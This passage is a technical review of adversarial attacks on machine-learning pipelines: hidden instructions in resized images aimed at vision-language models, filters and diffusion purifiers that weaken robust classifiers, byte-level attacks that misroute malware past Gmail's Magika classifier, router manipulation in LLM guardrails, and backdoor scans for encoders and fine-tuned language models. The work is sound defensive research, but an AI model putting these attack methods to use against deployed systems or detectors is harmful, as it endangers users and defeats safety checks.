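*Chameleon* (2025) reports success rates of 87% to 91% for hidden instructions across several prompts and resizing methods. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model and about 12 to 16 calls per attack. Because the attack adapts to the model it targets, these rates depend on the model as well as on the resizer. The paper proposes several defences for future work, including a check that the model interprets a picture the same way at different sizes.

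*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a vision-language model's description of the picture omits the hidden message at 512 × 512 pixels and includes it at 64 × 64. A product that compared the two descriptions could in principle catch every picture that meets this definition, but it would have to run the model twice. The paper doesn't claim that people would overlook the message. It treats 64 × 64 as a stress test, so it also examines the same pictures at sizes up to 336 × 336.

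A perfect resizer would ensure that the user and the model see the same picture, but models also follow instructions that are visible at full size. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), an attack that doesn't depend on resizing succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The defences included telling the model to treat the picture as data, compressing the picture heavily, and halving its resolution before enlarging it again. None of them brought the success rate close to zero for all three models.

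## Protective filters that weaken a robust classifier

Developers install a resizer because the classifier needs smaller pictures, but they install a protective filter to remove adversarial perturbations without retraining the classifier. A good filter can help a classifier that isn't robust. But if adversarial training has already made the classifier robust, several well-known filters make the composed system much easier to fool. The weakness in these filters is an oversight by their developers, not the result of sabotage.

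### Training on attacks that ignore the filter

The simplest filters, such as averaging neighbouring pixels or compressing the picture as a JPEG, need no training. Stronger smoothing removes more of the perturbation, but *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* found that beyond a certain strength it also lowers accuracy, because it damages features the classifier needs.

A learned denoiser is supposed to remove the perturbation and keep those features. Its developers first attack the classifier alone, looking for the perturbation

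δ₀ = the δ within the budget that maximises loss(F(x + δ))

They then adjust the filter until G(x + δ₀) resembles x, either in its pixels or in the classifier's scores, as with the denoiser by Liao and colleagues. F stays fixed, so δ₀ doesn't depend on the filter.

A tester who attacks the classifier F and then passes the attacked images through the filter G recreates the conditions G was trained under, so the filter looks effective. Researchers call such attacks oblivious, because the attacker doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does know about it maximises loss(F(G(x + δ))) instead, and G's training doesn't constrain its output on the resulting images.

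Pulling attacked inputs back to their originals can force a filter to magnify the differences between other inputs. Suppose natural inputs have the value 100 or 120 and an attacker can shift them by 8. A perfect filter returns 100 for everything up to 108, and 120 for everything from 112 upwards. Between 108 and 112, its output has to rise by 20 while its input rises by 4, so it magnifies changes by a factor of 5. This does no harm as long as no attacked input lands in that gap. Photographs aren't so neatly separated, so a real denoiser probably magnifies changes around some inputs that an attacker can reach.

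### Robust accuracy with and without a filter

*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* tested three denoisers in front of adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. The denoisers were HGD (by Liao and colleagues), APE-G and NRP, all networks that restore attacked images. The attacker knew both the filter and the classifier and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

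The table gives one classifier's accuracy in per cent. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard attack that changes the input in small steps, and DLR is a variant that measures the classifier's error differently. The last row shows the results for the paper's own remedy.

| Filter | Clean images | PGD | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 | 43.27 |
| APE-G | 82.54 | 27.35 | 30.68 |
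| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 | 10.23 |
| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 | 17.72 |
| Jointly trained filter | 83.65 | 41.65 | 42.75 |

All the filters leave clean accuracy the same or slightly higher, so they would all pass an acceptance test on ordinary images. But under PGD, HGD cuts robust accuracy from 43.29% to 7.86%. The paper calls this the robustness degradation effect, and it also occurred with two other adversarially trained classifiers. The researchers had trained the filters with a fourth classifier, but this mismatch doesn't explain the loss, because robust accuracy was only 13.84% with HGD in front of that classifier too.

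They also measured how much the images changed using the ℓ1 distance, which is based on the absolute changes to all pixel values. Attacked images were on average 7.51 from the originals before filtering and 18.68 after it. These figures appear to be averages in grey levels per pixel value, since an attacker who may change each value by up to 8 levels usually changes almost all of them by the full 8. If so, the classifier had learned to withstand changes of up to 8 levels but received changes averaging about 19.

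The distance is good evidence that the filter adds noise of its own, but it doesn't prove that this noise causes the errors. HGD also added noise in Liao and colleagues' tests, yet accuracy rose. Measuring how much the filter changes clean images would help separate its ordinary side effects from its response to the attack.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) also found this effect, in a milder form, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They examined nine defences that run extra computations on each input, such as an optimisation that cleans it. Three of the input-cleaning defences weakened classifiers that were already robust, in the worst case cutting accuracy under attack from 49.3% to 43.8%, and made classification 40 to 407 times slower. Another input-cleaning defence raised this accuracy from 0% to 33.7% for a non-robust classifier, although its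 developers had reported 69.71%. Whether a filter helps therefore depends partly on how robust the classifier was without it.

### Training the filter on attacks against the pipeline

*Improving White-box Robustness* attributes the weakness to the usual training, in which the attacked images are generated without taking the filter into account and the loss ignores the filter's own vulnerability. To test the first explanation, the researchers retrained APE-G and HGD with their original losses but computed the attacks on F∘G. Both became more robust, but not enough to recover the robustness lost by adding the filter.

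Their full remedy, joint adversarial training, also changes the loss. Each round has two steps:

1. Find a perturbation within the budget that moves the composed system's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image.
2. Adjust the filter, and only the filter, to reduce the harm that this perturbation does.

The loss in the second step has three parts. The first penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the classifier's internal features for the clean and the attacked image, with more weight on images that are hard for the system. The third penalises the pixel distance between G(x + δ) and x, which helps the filter work with other classifiers. Hu and colleagues trained their amplifying module in a similar loop, except that both steps served the attacker.

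Joint training raises robust accuracy to 41.65%, from 7.86% with the older HGD filter, but the classifier had 43.29% with no filter. In a variant, the researchers updated a classifier along with the filter during training and then moved the filter to other classifiers. With this filter, the classifier in the table reached 43.89%, slightly above its unfiltered accuracy, but another classifier fell from 43.56% to 42.82%. So the remedy repairs the filter but gives developers little reason to put it in front of a robust classifier, unless the extra point of clean accuracy is worth the computation.

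### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

The best-known purifier of recent years, DiffPure, doesn't learn from attacks. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure adds random noise to the input and lets the model remove it again:

noisy input = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · random noise

The number a lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller a means more noise. Enough noise masks the perturbation, and the model then restores a natural-looking picture. Too much noise also obscures the picture, so the developer has to choose an intermediate amount.

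DiffPure is hard to test because an attacker needs gradients through a long chain of random steps. The usual way of computing them stores every intermediate result, which takes too much memory, so early evaluations used approximations. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on DiffPure for CIFAR-10, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| How the attack computes gradients | Robust accuracy |
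|---|---|
| Treats the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.40% |
| Approximation in DiffPure's original evaluation | 71.29% |
| Improved attack from 2023 | 51.13% |
| Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 random runs per step | 45.83% |
| The same with 40 random runs | 45.64% |
| The same with 400 steps and 20 random runs | 46.16% |

The purifier is the same in every row, so more than 35 points of its apparent robustness came from weak attacks. But doubling the attacker's effort hardly changes the last three figures, which suggests that most of the remaining 46% is real, at least against this kind of attack.

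Du, Hill and Cai (2026) reached a similar figure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their method stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42.75%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% or 34% depending on the classifier, though the test used only 100 images.

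An ordinary classifier without a purifier has 0% accuracy under such attacks, so diffusion purifiers clearly help. Li and colleagues improved on DiffPure by fine-tuning the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. Placed in front of a larger classifier, their version, ADBM, achieved 47.7% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure. The best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison reached 70.72%.

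That classifier, however, was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy fell to 8.48% under ℓ1 attacks and 28.98% under ℓ2 attacks, while ADBM's was 49.6% and 63.3%. A developer who can't predict the type of attack might reasonably prefer the purifier.

### Why some purifiers hold up

Randomness explains part of the difference. An attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most of the random noise the purifier might add. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers in advance and concluded that diffusion purifiers then cannot remove adversarial perturbations. If so, their robustness comes mainly from randomness hiding the best direction of attack.

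But randomness alone doesn't make a purifier robust. Du and colleagues also tested a purifier based on an energy model, a network that scores how natural an image looks. The purifier nudges the image towards better scores in 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy under attack was 54.90% in an earlier evaluation that used approximate gradients, but only 6.08% with exact gradients.

The purifier's training data also affects robustness. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food, robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for a similar model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Clean accuracy with the food model was still 82.75%, so a customer who tested only ordinary images would see some loss of accuracy but not the collapse in robust accuracy.

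ADBM adds evidence for training on the whole pipeline. During fine-tuning, Li and colleagues chose perturbations that made the fixed classifier mislabel the purified image. When they chose perturbations without the classifier, average robust accuracy over the three norms fell from 53.5% to 50.1%, not far above DiffPure's 49.1%.

Another difference is that these diffusion purifiers were placed in front of ordinary classifiers, which had no robustness to lose, while HGD was placed in front of robust ones. The results therefore don't show that a diffusion purifier is safe to add to an adversarially trained classifier.

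They also apply only to perturbations within the usual norms. *TARO* (2026) tests a low-frequency attack that changes broad areas of the picture and aims to look natural instead of obeying a norm. It reports that the attack reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy and that TARO's own purifier did substantially better.

### One attack on many purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether a company can stay safe by keeping its choice of purifier secret. They computed each perturbation on a substitute pipeline, a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM followed by an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. They then submitted the same perturbed image to pipelines with eight other purifiers, which they had not queried or used for gradients. The budget was 4/255, and any wrong label counted as a success.

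The next table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns show how often the attack succeeded when the attacker prepared it on the classifier alone, through an averaging filter, or through DDIM.

| Purifier in the target | Clean accuracy | Classifier alone | Averaging filter | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter | 87.0 | 31.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
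| Gaussian noise and blur | 89.0 | 32.8 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 89.4 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 95.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.4 | 24.8 | 44.4 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 95.4 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 95.6 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 97.8 | 6.2 | 13.2 | 91.2 |

The attack through DDIM succeeded 80.4% of the time on average when the classifier without a purifier is included, and 79.5% across the eight purifiers alone. The 80.4% includes some mistakes that the attack didn't cause. For instance, the classifier gets 13% of the clean images wrong behind the averaging filter.

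An attack works much better when it is prepared on a strong purifier than on a weak one. A perturbation that survives a diffusion model usually survives an averaging filter too, but one that survives an averaging filter may depend on details that a diffusion model removes. Wang and colleagues also added small random changes to images and mapped where each purifier's output responded. The maps overlapped for every pair of purifiers, so very different methods seem to leave some of the same places open to attack.

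Li and colleagues also prepared attacks on an undefended classifier, using a dataset of house numbers, and ADBM still classified 92.88% of the images correctly. This is consistent with the results above because the attacker ignored the purifier, as in the "classifier alone" column, where most diffusion purifiers also do well. Keeping the purifier secret protects against an attacker who doesn't know there is one, but much less against an attacker who guesses and uses a public purifier as a stand-in.

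When many systems share one purifier, the danger depends on whether they also share a classifier. Wang and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 in every pipeline, so their attacker had access to the exact classifier but not the purifier. If a vendor sells the purifier with a public classifier, an attacker can prepare one image that probably works on every customer's system. Replacing the purifier in some systems, or switching between several purifiers at random, would help only a little.

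Customers with their own classifiers are probably safer. In a separate test without purifiers, perturbations computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time with the simple attack and 14.3% with the best of seven attacks. Perturbations computed through a purifier might transfer better, so somebody should repeat the test with a purifier in front of each classifier. Whatever the result, a shared purifier gives the attacker exact knowledge of one of the two parts of each system.

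### Testing the filter and the classifier together

To find out whether a filter helps, a developer has to compare the robust accuracy of F with that of F∘G, attacking each as strongly as possible. The attack on F∘G should use exact gradients through the filter, averaged over the filter's randomness. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) follows this practice, with the same 200 steps and 20 random runs that Li and colleagues used.

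Not every recent paper does. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% for a purifier without randomness, even when the attacker knows everything about it. But the attack in that test approximates the purifier's gradients, and a similar shortcut overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 35 points. The figure could hold up under exact gradients, but for now it is weak evidence.

The tester should also try attacks prepared on the classifier alone, because gradients through a complicated defence can be misleading. Croce and colleagues showed this with a defence that adds a stabilising layer inside the classifier. On AutoAttack images computed without that layer, the defended classifier's accuracy was 60.9%, apparently better than the original classifier's 53.9%. But AutoAttack returns the unchanged image when it fails and stops once it succeeds. When Croce and colleagues instead increased the error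 as far as possible on every image, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the original's.

Such tests also matter for newer products. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied AI agents that read web pages, where a seller could alter a product picture to mislead them. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy on attacked shop pages was 40.0% if the seller didn't know about the compression and 8.3% if the seller did. With added noise as the defence, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

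## The file-type classifier in Gmail's malware detection

Gmail's malware detection uses a file-type classifier that selects which detector will examine each file. Unlike a filter or a resizer, it leaves the input unchanged. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) showed that small changes to a malicious file could make the classifier send it to the wrong detector.

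The module, Magika, is a small neural network that Google built to identify file types, and nobody sabotaged it. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) described in *Magika* how they developed it and warned that attackers might mislead it with small changes. Seven of the ten people who later attacked Magika had helped to build it.

### How Gmail chooses a detector

Gmail first checks each attachment for the signatures of known malware. If it finds none, Magika and some simpler tools identify the file's type. A scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs, then looks for malware that is harder to recognise. These scanners take too much computing power to run on every file. Google's *Magika* (2024) reports that the traffic from Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing amounts to hundreds of billions of files a week.

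Magika reads 512 bytes from the beginning of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end. The version under attack used these 1,536 bytes to compute a probability for each of 113 file types. Each type has its own confidence threshold, and Magika returns the most probable type that exceeds its threshold. If none does, it returns a generic label such as "unknown".

Write G(x) for the type that Magika assigns to the file x, and Fⱼ for the scanner that handles type j. The final verdict is

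F_G(x)(x)

where G(x) is the subscript that selects the scanner. In the image cases, F received only G(x). Here the scanner receives the file itself, so the product J_F J_G δ from the start of the report doesn't apply. Magika never enlarges the attacker's change, and whichever scanner runs receives exactly x + δ.

Suppose the PDF scanner would recognise a malicious PDF even after an attacker changed a few bytes. The attacker only has to make Magika classify the file as a Windows program. The scanner for Windows programs then searches the PDF for things that PDFs don't contain and finds nothing. The PDF scanner's robustness doesn't help because that scanner never runs. The attacker needs gradients only from Magika and doesn't have to know how any scanner works.

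An attacker who misroutes a file needs the wrong scanner to miss it, and can't be sure that no other scanner will catch it. An attack on an image resizer is more predictable, because the attacker can compute exactly what the classifier will receive and be fairly sure of its answer.

### Attacks on Magika alone

When the study began, Gmail ran the same version of Magika that Google had published. Nasr and colleagues guessed this, then confirmed it by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the published model's. Anyone could therefore have computed a white-box attack on this part of a production system. The researchers had the Gmail team's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts.

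The perturbation budget is the number of bytes changed. The attack uses gradients to shortlist promising changes, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. On 1,130 test files, ten of each type, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them.

Many of those changes would have damaged the files. In a second test, the researchers changed only bytes that can vary without affecting how a file opens or what it does, using seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, and always succeeded with more. Thirteen bytes are less than 1% of what Magika reads and a far smaller share of a file of several megabytes.

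Keeping the changes small matters less for malware than for pictures. A person may notice a heavily altered photograph, but hardly anyone reads the bytes of an attachment, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it runs. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the byte count mainly to compare defences. They checked that the malicious behaviour survived in the files from their Gmail demonstration, but did not check this across all formats.

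### One malicious PDF sent through Gmail

The 90% figure covers files that Magika misclassified, not malware that Gmail delivered. The researchers report a single demonstration against the whole pipeline. They chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that it would pass the signature check. They then altered it to mislead both Magika and traditional file-type tools, and removed the file extension. Gmail delivered the file to another of their accounts.

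The extension mattered because Gmail appeared to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, whatever Magika returned. But a file without an extension is less useful to an attacker, since the recipient's computer may fail to open it. This one opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension.

The paper doesn't describe a control test using the same PDF without its extension but with its original bytes. If Gmail had blocked that version, it would be clear that the altered one got through because it was misrouted. The pipeline's design makes that explanation likely. But one delivered file isn't enough to estimate how often the wrong scanner misses malware that the right one would catch. Google would have to run a large collection of malware through both the right and the wrong scanners to measure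 that.

It's also unclear whether Magika made Gmail weaker overall. The older tools rely on handwritten rules, and adding a space to a file can change how they classify it. Google reports that Magika let Gmail scan 11% more files with its specialised document scanners. Gmail therefore probably caught more ordinary malware with Magika, even though anyone could compute Magika's weaknesses. Removing Magika would only have brought back the older routing. Gmail would have to run every scanner on every file to remove the weakness altogether.

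### Keeping the production model private

Google could stop publishing the exact model that Gmail uses. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could get around this by training substitute models. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, training code and defence method, and can collect similar files, but doesn't know the private model's parameters or secret settings.

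The researchers first retrained Magika from a different random starting point and kept the new model private. Attacks prepared on one substitute model and limited to changing 10 bytes fooled the private model 35% of the time. Attacks designed to fool many substitutes at once succeeded nearly as often as a direct attack. Changing the architecture, or secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads, also helped only until the attacker trained enough substitutes. Attacks on the model with secret reading positions succeeded more than 90% of the time when the attacker used up to 4,096 substitutes.

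Adversarial training worked against attacks that changed no more bytes than the attacks used in training. As the number of changed bytes rose past that limit, the attack soon succeeded almost every time, so a malware author can get past the defense by changing more bytes.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unmodified files, from 99% to 97% when the model trained against 10-byte changes and to below 90% when it trained against 15-byte changes. If Magika handles 100 billion files a week, each lost percentage point means about a billion more misclassified files a week. The real figure would depend on the mix of files, because the test set has equal numbers of each type. The researchers did not pursue this defence.

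They also fine-tuned the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's. This hindered attackers who used only the published model, but attackers could train their own substitutes in the same way.

### Scrambling the bytes with a secret key

The defence that Google adopted partly encrypts the bytes before they reach the network. It uses AES, a standard cipher that substitutes and mixes bytes in repeated rounds using a secret key. Full encryption would make the network far too sensitive to tiny changes in the file, so the defence splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks and applies a single round to each. This leaves enough pattern for the network to learn the file types. An attacker without the key can train substitute networks with other keys, but those networks learn from differently scrambled bytes.

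Against this version, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. In the main test of the defence, the attacker trained 512 substitutes with different keys and searched for changes that fooled all of them. Magika's original training took almost seven days on one graphics card. At that rate, training 512 substitutes would take nearly ten years on one card or about a month on 120 cards, although an attacker might succeed with shorter training.

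In their conclusion, Nasr and colleagues say the defence makes the classifier 75% more robust, but they don't define this figure. It may be the drop in the attack's success rate, since a fall from 95% to 20% would be 75 percentage points, but the paper doesn't show this calculation. The 20% success rate at 50 bytes is easier to interpret. It measures how often an attack prepared on substitutes fools the file-type classifier, not how much malware gets past Gmail.

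Comparing this result with the earlier 90% success rate at 13 bytes would exaggerate the benefit, because the earlier attacker knew the model's parameters. A fairer comparison is with the private models that had no encryption, against which attackers with many substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The researchers say that a single round doesn't greatly reduce clean accuracy, but they show the loss only in a graph, without stating a number. More rounds reduce accuracy significantly. One round adds less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes about six milliseconds.

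Google has deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks no longer work there. They concede that an attacker could succeed by obtaining the key, making a very large number of attempts against the live system, or changing many bytes. Enough random changes also mislead the defended model. AES is designed to spread small changes, so the scrambling probably magnifies a perturbation, whereas a smoothing filter would remove it. If so, the defence works because the attacker does not know which bytes to change.

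The key in Gmail doesn't protect other users of Magika. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports more than a million downloads a month and support for over 200 file types, but doesn't discuss adversarial attacks. A company that routes files with the public model gives attackers the kind of access they once had to Gmail's model. Nasr and colleagues tested an earlier version, so the number of bytes needed to fool the model may have changed. They have released the code for the defence, which a company could use to train a version with its own key.

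### Running several detectors

All these defences are meant to stop Magika from making mistakes. A system could also be designed so that one mistake does less harm. The study didn't test the following options, so their value is inferred.

Gmail could run more than one scanner when the file type is uncertain. Fratantonio and colleagues suggest that users could look at the several most likely types instead of one. Suppose the classifier gives an altered PDF a 60% probability of being a Windows program and a 35% probability of being a PDF. A system that runs the scanner for every type with a probability of at least 5% would still send the file to the PDF scanner. But an attacker who knows the rule can keep changing bytes until the probability for "PDF" falls below 5%. An experiment would be needed to measure how much harder this makes the attack.

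The "unknown" label helps only if Gmail then scans the file more. Google says that Magika leaves 3% of files unidentified, or 3 billion of every 100 billion. Running every scanner on these files may take too much computing power, but Gmail could run the scanners for the file types that most often carry malware.

Gmail could also run a scanner for every type that any of its tools reports. If the traditional tool returns "PDF" and Magika returns "Windows program", Gmail would run the scanners for both types, and an attacker would have to mislead every tool. The researchers' PDF did this in the demonstration. Attackers can easily remove a file's extension, so Gmail could also run extra scans on files without one.

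Some files are valid as two types at once. If the classifier returns only one label, such a file won't be sent to every scanner that should check it, even if the classifier is perfectly robust.

Random checks would help against large campaigns. If Gmail ran all its scanners on one file in a thousand, chosen at random, an attacker who sent 10,000 copies could expect about ten to be scanned this way, and changing a file's bytes wouldn't affect whether it was chosen. A single targeted email would still have a 99.9% chance of avoiding the random check.

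Developers now use similar designs to protect language models. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a router that can send a conversation to several of five specialised detectors. The system flags the conversation if any of them finds a violation, but treats it as safe if the router chooses no detector. An attacker who could force the router to choose none would avoid all five.

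Routing helped only modestly in their tests. On data from the same sources as the training data, the best version told safe from unsafe conversations with 89.2% accuracy, the same as the best single detector. On data from other sources, it reached 87.1%, compared with 84.8% for the best single detector. Other routers choose which language model answers a request. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), attackers can word a request so that such a router sends it to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

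## What an audit of a module can and cannot show

Nasr and colleagues found Magika's weakness by attacking the module on its own before they sent malware through Gmail. A buyer could audit any module in a similar way before connecting it to a working system. The simplest audits only run the module on ordinary inputs. More demanding ones search for harmful inputs, examine the weights or check where the module came from.

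### Accuracy tests and random noise

An accuracy test compares the downstream system's accuracy on ordinary inputs with and without the module. It would catch the super-resolution module that turned war planes into tractor trailers, provided the buyer checks each class separately. Most of the others, including the tilted street-number classifier, the amplifying module by Hu and colleagues and the protective filters, would pass because they hardly change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

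Adding random noise to the test inputs takes the buyer outside the ordinary data, but usually in a harmless direction. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove this for an input that lies at distance ε from a flat boundary between two classes. If the tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r, where r is at least ε, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

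½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of dimensions. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary counts, and in a space with many dimensions that part is tiny. For CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, noise up to ten times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation would cross the boundary at most about once in ten million tries.

The researchers also tested real networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of classes apart on three datasets, and used two ready-made classifiers for ImageNet. They attacked each image using gradients, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on the images for which the attack had fooled the network. The noise columns give the share of those images for which at least one random perturbation also fooled the network.

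| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Noise up to 5 times as long | Noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | 1.4% |

The 40.57% for CIFAR-10 is far above the theorem's limit for a flat boundary. Real boundaries may curve, or the attack may not have found the shortest perturbation. If the shortest one was half as long as the one found, a result like this would be within the limit. The formula predicts poorly for a particular network, but noise was least effective on ImageNet, which has by far the most dimensions.

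A buyer can learn more about a module by measuring how far its output moves than by watching for changed labels. For example, in a steganogram decoder for CIFAR-10 with one tilted direction and k = 450, random noise of length 1 has a component of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, along the flat direction. The decoder turns this component into a change of about 8, whereas an identity layer would leave the noise at length 1. Measuring the output would therefore expose this decoder even if the noise were too faint to change any label. The test works because the decoder is linear and the buyer knows how a decoder without this weakness would behave. It could miss the weakness in a trained network, which can amplify a carefully aimed perturbation and still respond normally to noise.

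### Adversarial search on the module alone

Instead of relying on chance, the buyer can search for the perturbation that changes the module's output most:

maximise ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The search starts from a small random δ, because the gradient of the squared distance is zero when δ is zero. It repeatedly moves δ in the direction that increases the distance fastest and trims it to the budget. The buyer repeats this for many inputs and starting points, then divides the largest output change by the size of δ. The search needs neither labels nor a downstream system. For the decoder, the first gradient points almost exactly along the flat direction, and the search returns a factor of about 450.

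The next table gives the likely results of these tests for the modules described so far. Most entries are inferences from how the modules work, since nobody seems to have run all three tests on them.

| Module | Accuracy test | Noise, measuring the output | Adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganogram decoder | probably misses it | catches it | catches it |
| Amplifying network | misses it | unknown | probably catches it |
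| Encoder altered for one chosen input | misses it | misses it | misses it unless the buyer has that input |
| Honest public encoder | misses the weakness | probably misses it | catches it, but would flag most encoders |
| Nearest-neighbour resizer | misses the weakness | misses it | depends on the norm |
| HGD filter | misses the weakness | unknown | probably catches it |
| Magika | misses the weakness | unknown | catches it |

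The buyer has to choose the norm carefully. For the resizer, a search with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would find nothing unusual, but a search that limits the number of changed pixels would quickly find that a small share of the input pixels controls the whole output.

A large output change also doesn't prove that a module is dangerous, because the change may not affect the downstream system's answer, as with the toy module that stretched only the second number. A buyer who has the downstream system can instead search for inputs that make the final answer wrong. A vendor who sells one module to many customers usually can't do this and has to report how far the module's output moves.

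A module may still be weak even if the search finds nothing. Tanay and colleagues point out that computing the smallest adversarial perturbation is intractable for most models, so testers rely on gradients, which can be misleading. They are likely to be misleading for the amplifying network, since its rugged loss surface made short attacks with large steps fail.

### Reading the weights

A linear module consists of a single matrix, which a buyer can analyse completely. Consider only one main direction and the flat direction that controls it. The decoder's matrix M then has the rows (1, k) and (0, 1). Its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of

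MᵀM, which has the rows (1, k) and (k, k² + 1)

The two eigenvalues have a sum of k² + 2 and a product of 1. For k = 450 they are about 202,502 and 0.000005, so the singular values are about 450 and 0.002. The identity's singular values are both 1.

The buyer should use the singular values of M rather than its eigenvalues, which are both 1 whatever k is. The attacker can't hide the tilt by storing the layer in pixel coordinates, because rotating the axes leaves the singular values unchanged. The attacker could choose a smaller k, but the hidden message would then be easier to see.

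This check is clear because an untampered decoder would be the identity, whose singular values are all 1. Some legitimate modules, however, have large singular values. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, divides each principal component by its standard deviation, which strongly stretches directions in which the data vary little. A large singular value in a whitening module shows that the module is fragile, but not that someone sabotaged it.

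In a deep network, the matrix of derivatives changes from one input to the next, so its singular values at one input describe the network only near that input. Multiplying the largest singular values of all the layers gives an upper limit on stretching that holds for every input (Lipschitz certificates build on such limits), but this limit is often much too high. Ten layers that each stretch one direction by a factor of 2 could together stretch by a factor of 1,024, but only if those directions lined up. Networks that nobody has tampered with also stretch some directions strongly, which is why attackers can fool ordinary classifiers with tiny perturbations even without a module in front.

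Honest models of the same design give the buyer a better reference for judging a suspect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes this comparison for language models, using the weight changes from fine-tuning. Its original detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A version that rescales the weight changes to a typical size flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in a run with 50 suspects.

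Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass all six about one time in twenty. The margin also shrank on models other than the one used for development. On Qwen, an open language model, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which was set from a single clean model.

### Scanning encoders for backdoors

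In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023), the scanner DECREE looks for a side effect of planted triggers. A backdoored encoder gives nearly the same features to every picture with the trigger. Feng and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature lists point in the same direction. For pictures with the trigger, the similarity averaged 0.99 in a backdoored encoder and 0.29 in a clean one.

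DECREE isn't given the trigger, so it searches for the smallest pattern that raises the similarity above 0.99 when stamped on every picture. It flags the encoder if that pattern is less than a tenth of the largest possible size. The search takes 15 to 20 seconds on small encoders and needs no labels or downstream classifier.

The team tested 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders, or 99.1%, and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, or 1.8%. Even at these rates, if one encoder in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, a buyer who scanned them all would get about 18 false alarms for each backdoored encoder the scan found.

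Scanning the finished classifier is less reliable than scanning the encoder it was built on. Feng and colleagues tried two older scanners on classifiers built on a backdoored encoder whose target was a picture of a house number. Both scanners found the backdoor when the classifier read house numbers, but missed it when the classifier recognised everyday objects or traffic signs. An encoder's vendor can't know every task its customers will use it for, so scanning the encoder itself makes more sense.

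An attacker who knew about DECREE could train the encoder to keep the features of triggered pictures apart. In the one test of this approach, DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack's success on another task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE may also miss triggers spread over the whole picture.

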